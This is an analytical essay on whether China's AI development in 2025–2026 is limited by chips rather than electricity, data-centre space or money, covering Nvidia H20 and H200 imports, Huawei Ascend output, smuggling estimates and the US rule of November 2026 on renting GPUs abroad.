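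But by the same logic, China's AI scaling is limited by chips. A power shortage in the United States would improve China's relative position without giving it any more compute. To replace one Blackwell, which draws 2 kilowatts, a Chinese company needs about three Ascends, which together draw 4.5. The company can easily find the extra 2.5 kilowatts but will struggle to find the three Ascends. Patel, Nishball and Xie concluded in April 2025 that China had "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints".

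Chinese chips' higher electricity use also offsets most or all of the savings from China's cheaper power. Industrial electricity costs about 30% less in China than in the United States, according to Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters. But Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to generate the same number of tokens, according to Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*. The electricity for a token therefore costs between 91% and 105% of what it would cost on an H20 in the United States. The Chinese chips compare even less favourably with Nvidia's Blackwell. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have responded by cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips.

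Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an Ascend. Solar projects in some eastern regions sell power for up to 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian policy publication The Strategist. At that price, a year's power for one Ascend would cost about 5,700 yuan, roughly a twentieth of the August 2026 price of a 910C. A data centre would pay more than this wholesale price, but even at twice the price, the power would cost far less than the chip.

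### Power in the wrong places

Much of China's wind and solar power comes from the north and west, while most users of AI live near the coast. When the grid cannot absorb or move the power, operators cut the plants' output, which is called curtailment. China curtailed 6.6% of its solar power in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier, and Tibet curtailed 34%, according to Reuters. The government's plan accepts curtailment of around 10% nationally.

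Wind and solar produced about 2,300 terawatt-hours in 2025, so each percentage point lost is about 23 terawatt-hours, more than the Ascend chips made in a year would need. But much of the surplus comes on sunny or windy afternoons, and a company that has paid 110,000 yuan for a chip wants to run it all night too. Chinese data centres rely mainly on the grid, with coal providing much of the steady supply, according to Rystad Energy.

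One solution is to send electricity between provinces. China could transmit 370 gigawatts this way at the end of 2025, according to S&P Global, and the government plans to raise west-to-east transmission from 340 gigawatts to more than 420 by 2030. The other solution is to build data centres near cheap power and send the data over fibre-optic cables. Companies do this under Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme Beijing launched in the early 2020s.

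Ma (2026) points out in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which have some of the highest curtailment rates. He thinks Beijing now wants computing to absorb surplus renewable power.

This works well for training, because no user is waiting for an answer, but less well for chatbots and other services that need quick responses. According to The Strategist, many data centres in western China also lacked fast fibre connections, skilled workers and local customers. Local officials built them anyway, with subsidies, to attract investment and improve their political standing. Some now use only 20% to 30% of their capacity.

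Moving data centres can also strain the grid in their new location. Data centres already use more than 10% of the electricity in northern Hebei, according to Yicai Global's article on grid strain. In August 2026, 11 computing centres there freed up more than 100 megawatts within about 10 minutes during an evening peak. If data centres can do this regularly, the grid can serve more of them with the same power plants, although pausing chips reduces how much computing they do.

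### Why are data centres empty when chips are scarce?

Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, who counted more than 24 gigawatts building by building. Rystad Energy estimates 32 gigawatts, and Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) forecast 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

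Forecasts of electricity use differ almost as much. The highest is the government's own, which Liao (2026) reports in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* (roughly, "National computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours last year"). Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* forecasts nearly as much.

| Source | Capacity | Electricity use in 2030 | Share of national demand in 2030 |
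|---|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Over 24 GW in September 2026, plus about 20 GW scheduled and 30 GW announced | Not given | Not given |
| Goldman Sachs | 30 GW in 2025 | Not given | Not given |
| Rystad Energy | 32 GW in 2025, 40 GW in 2026, 60 GW in 2030 | 289 TWh | 2.3% |
| Bernstein, cited by Reuters | Not given | About 400 TWh | 3% |
| Wood Mackenzie | Not given | 774 TWh | 6% |
| National Energy Administration, cited by Liao | Not given | 800 TWh | About 6% |

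Rystad Energy counts only announced projects and says more will probably follow. A great many more would be needed to reach the government's forecast of 800 terawatt-hours a year, which is an average draw of 91 gigawatts. All the existing, scheduled and announced capacity in the SemiAnalysis count adds up to only about 74 gigawatts. The increase from 170 terawatt-hours in 2025 could run about 40 million Ascend chips, including cooling. Ordinary servers will use some of it, but the forecast still seems to depend on a much larger supply of chips than China has now. Wood Mackenzie's forecast was only 479 terawatt-hours in July 2025, so these estimates can change quickly.

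Many existing data centres are partly empty, mainly because their owners built them for a different kind of computing. A traditional rack draws a few kilowatts, while the racks of a CloudMatrix 384 average about 35, so a building designed for traditional racks needs new power and cooling equipment before it can hold a CloudMatrix. Other centres have suitable equipment but are in regions with few customers, or stand idle outside peak hours, according to speakers in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). One speaker, a Tencent cloud executive, said that demand for compute was growing three times faster than supply, though his company has an interest in saying so.

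If a country puts up data centres faster than it can get chips to fill them, some will stand empty, so empty data centres are no evidence against a chip shortage. Idle older chips are only weak evidence against one, because a company training a large model cannot simply combine thousands of old chips scattered across several provinces.

Idle modern chips would be a better objection. The Strategist sees the electricity subsidies as a sign of weak demand, but Huawei's sold-out 910C and rising prices suggest that demand for good chips is strong. Some lower- and mid-tier capacity is idle, however, which Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes partly to incompatible software and poor scheduling. Fixing those problems would give China more usable compute without new chips.

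## Can China get more compute without making more chips?

China can buy foreign chips, smuggle them, rent servers abroad or pool the chips it already has. Legal imports could add the most compute, but few have arrived. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's better chips to China until late 2025, and since then China has kept out most of the chips it could have bought. Some Chinese AI companies relied heavily on servers rented abroad until the United States restricted these rentals in November 2026.

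### Legal imports

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the US limits. It is good at some kinds of inference but has only about 15% of the processing power of an H100. In 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, then said it would approve sales. Chinese regulators then banned imports to promote domestic chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia made 1.46 million H20s in 2024 and 2025. Together they have the processing power of about 220,000 H100s.

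The H200 matches the H100's processing power and has more and faster memory. According to IFP, it has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that President Trump said, after meeting President Xi in 2025, that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and that the United States began reviewing export applications case by case in January 2026. Ten Chinese companies won approval, each reportedly for up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If each company bought 100,000, the million H200s would provide more compute than all the Ascends Huawei is making in 2026.

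But Beijing let in very few H200s. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). That month officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China but did not explain why.

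The reports suggest that only tens of thousands of H200s had officially reached the mainland by then. According to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, although in August it had forecast no data-centre revenue there. Epoch AI's price for the newer B300 and the rental prices in IFP's study suggest that an H200 costs about $22,000, so $2.4 billion would buy about 110,000 H200s.

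Two unnamed sources say 600,000 Nvidia H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because that many H200s would cost about $13 billion. If the figure is right, these chips could add compute equal to almost 70% of Huawei's 2026 output. Another 50,000 H200s would add only about 6%.

Most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Servers for 600,000 H200s would draw up to 765 megawatts. The mainland could easily supply that, so electricity limits their use only because most of them can't leave Hong Kong.

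### What unlimited sales would do

In December 2025, just before news broke that Washington would allow H200 exports to China, IFP modelled unlimited sales of the chip. It compared how much of the AI compute produced in 2026 would go to the US and to China. The result depends partly on whether American companies use 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support 4-bit arithmetic, but H200s don't. IFP assumed that Huawei's chips don't either, but Epoch AI says the Ascend 950 does, so the 4-bit figures may overstate the US lead.

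| Scenario | US lead with 8-bit arithmetic | US lead if American companies use 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, low Chinese demand | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, high Chinese demand | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

(IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.) In the model, a given sum buys 70% as much compute when spent on H200s as on Blackwells, because the H200 is older. The model also includes some smuggled Blackwells and up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies. H200s need much of the same memory and packaging capacity as Blackwells, so when these are scarce, making chips for China can also leave fewer for the United States.

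IFP argues that imports would add to China's compute without replacing Chinese chips. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so it could still sell all its Ascends if some companies bought H200s. Beijing can also guarantee demand for Huawei's chips by telling state-backed buyers to use domestic ones. The 910C sold out the month H200s began to arrive, which fits IFP's argument but is weak evidence because the deliveries were small.

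Supporters of exports reply that sales would slow Chinese chipmakers by taking away customers and the feedback that improves their products. The argument is most persuasive for software. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's, but expects it to improve faster if Chinese labs have to use Ascends and help fix the problems they find. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. If DeepSeek could buy plenty of H200s, it would have less reason to try Ascends again.

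IFP answers that Beijing is already pushing DeepSeek to work with Huawei, and that better software won't help much if Huawei can't make enough chips. This is convincing while memory is so scarce, but it will be less so around 2028, when Huawei should have much more Chinese memory and may need to compete for customers. China's chip shortage in 2026 is partly its own choice, because Beijing is giving up compute now to protect its chip industry. It seems to agree with the exporters that imports would hurt that industry.

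### Smuggling

Nobody knows exactly how many finished chips smugglers bring into China. Barath Harithas's CSIS paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* leaves them out of its count of China's AI chips because they are too hard to quantify. Reuters' sources described the H200 shipments arriving through intermediaries and indirect routes as small, according to the AsiaOne article on Hong Kong.

Prices suggest that smugglers are far from meeting demand. An H200 server with eight chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Eight B300 chips would cost about $320,000 at Epoch AI's price, so even allowing for the rest of the server, Chinese buyers are paying several times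 the normal price.

Smuggled memory could help Huawei more, because memory limits its output. In an Epoch AI scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories, and its output rises from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. That is still only about 11% of Nvidia's output, mainly because Huawei gets much less compute from each gigabyte of memory.

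Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible. Even at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers very low, it would cost more than $40 billion. That would buy about 2.7 billion gigabytes, or 13 times the capacity of all the foreign HBM that China stockpiled before the controls. Smaller amounts would still matter to Huawei, which already uses some smuggled memory.

### Renting servers abroad

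A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting servers in countries such as Malaysia. The US rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.

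"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Regulators calculate this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H200s, or about 220 of the newer B300s. In early 2025, the largest American training clusters already had about 100,000 chips.

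Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several linked data centres, because the rule counts them together. The rule also applies if an operator imports chips for someone else and later rents them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies.

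Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

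Moonshot's forecast is good evidence that chips are the scarce input. If Moonshot needed only electricity and data centre space, it could move its work to China, which has spare power and partly empty data centres. It expects to slow to half its pace because it cannot get enough comparable chips there. Some of that slowdown may also come from losing Nvidia's better software, and Moonshot stands to suffer from the rule.

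Z.AI's delay is weaker evidence. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

The rental market also suggests that Chinese companies were important customers. Data centres in Asia have begun looking for American clients to replace them, according to The Business Times. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, though the rule may not be the only reason.

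### Pooling chips

China could also concentrate its chips in one place. In his study for CSIS, Harithas estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that these totals mattered less than how many chips China's best-equipped lab could use. If China gave one lab enough chips for a top model, that lab could match the leading American labs in training. He thought China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, like xAI's in Memphis, and might keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

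DeepSeek's success gives his argument some support. Gregory Allen's CSIS report on DeepSeek and Huawei cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including 30,000 H20s. With them, DeepSeek built models comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024.

But Harithas overestimated how many chips China would have. He assumed it would get 1.9 million Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, made up of H20s and B20s (a Blackwell version planned for China). IFP's estimate is 1.46 million H20s, and Washington refused to let Nvidia sell a Blackwell chip to China. He also expected Huawei to make 1.9 million Ascends in those two years. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025, so reaching his total would have required 1.1 million in 2024, which is unlikely. China probably still has enough chips for a cluster of 100,000, but Ascends are a poor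 substitute for Nvidia chips in training, as DeepSeek found.

Harithas himself thought that pooling would work only for a while, because training a single leading model could take millions of chips by 2030. Even a million H100s would provide more compute than Huawei's entire 2026 output. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, and if one lab got them all, other Chinese companies would get none of that year's Ascends. Pooling can therefore help China train its best model sooner, but it doesn't increase the country's total compute.

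More efficient software has a similar limit. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that every year, better algorithms triple what developers can do with the same compute. This helps China, but American labs get much of the benefit too, and they generally use the gains to train better models.

Allen thinks the controls can slow China but cannot stop it. He says that their success depends on preventing large-scale chip smuggling and keeping Huawei and SMIC from becoming a real alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, and that both will be extremely difficult. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

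Harithas and Allen disagree less than it may seem. Slowing China's chip supply could keep it behind, even while Huawei grows quickly, if leading models need many more chips each year. The delay will matter much less if progress comes to depend less on compute.

### Is money the real limit?

Chinese companies spend far less on data centres than American ones, so they might be short of money rather than chips. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2025 that Chinese AI providers would invest $70 billion in data centres. At Epoch AI's price for a B300, Nvidia's 2026 output would cost about $240 billion, and Nvidia's main customers are American companies. Even if the Chinese providers spent all $70 billion in one year, that would be less than a third of the $240 billion, which leaves out other suppliers' chips and every data-centre cost besides chips.

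But companies cannot buy chips that are not for sale. At late-2026 prices, Huawei's whole output of AI chips for the year would cost only about $28 billion. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which the United States allows it to sell to China. Those orders come to more than $35 billion at list price. The cards may not be delivered, because Beijing has blocked a similar Nvidia card before. But the companies clearly have money to spend, as the tripling of H200 server prices also suggests.

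Low spending therefore results mostly from the chip shortage, at least for the large internet companies. Lack of money is a bigger constraint for smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI, which have competed partly by building models cheaply. They may not be able to outbid ByteDance for chips as prices rise.

Money could become the main limit if both governments allowed unlimited imports. Epoch AI's production figures imply that China would need about 4 million H200s in a year to reduce Nvidia's lead over Huawei from 26-fold to fourfold. The chips would cost nearly $90 billion before tariffs, servers and buildings, which is more than Goldman Sachs expected Chinese AI providers to spend on data centres in total.
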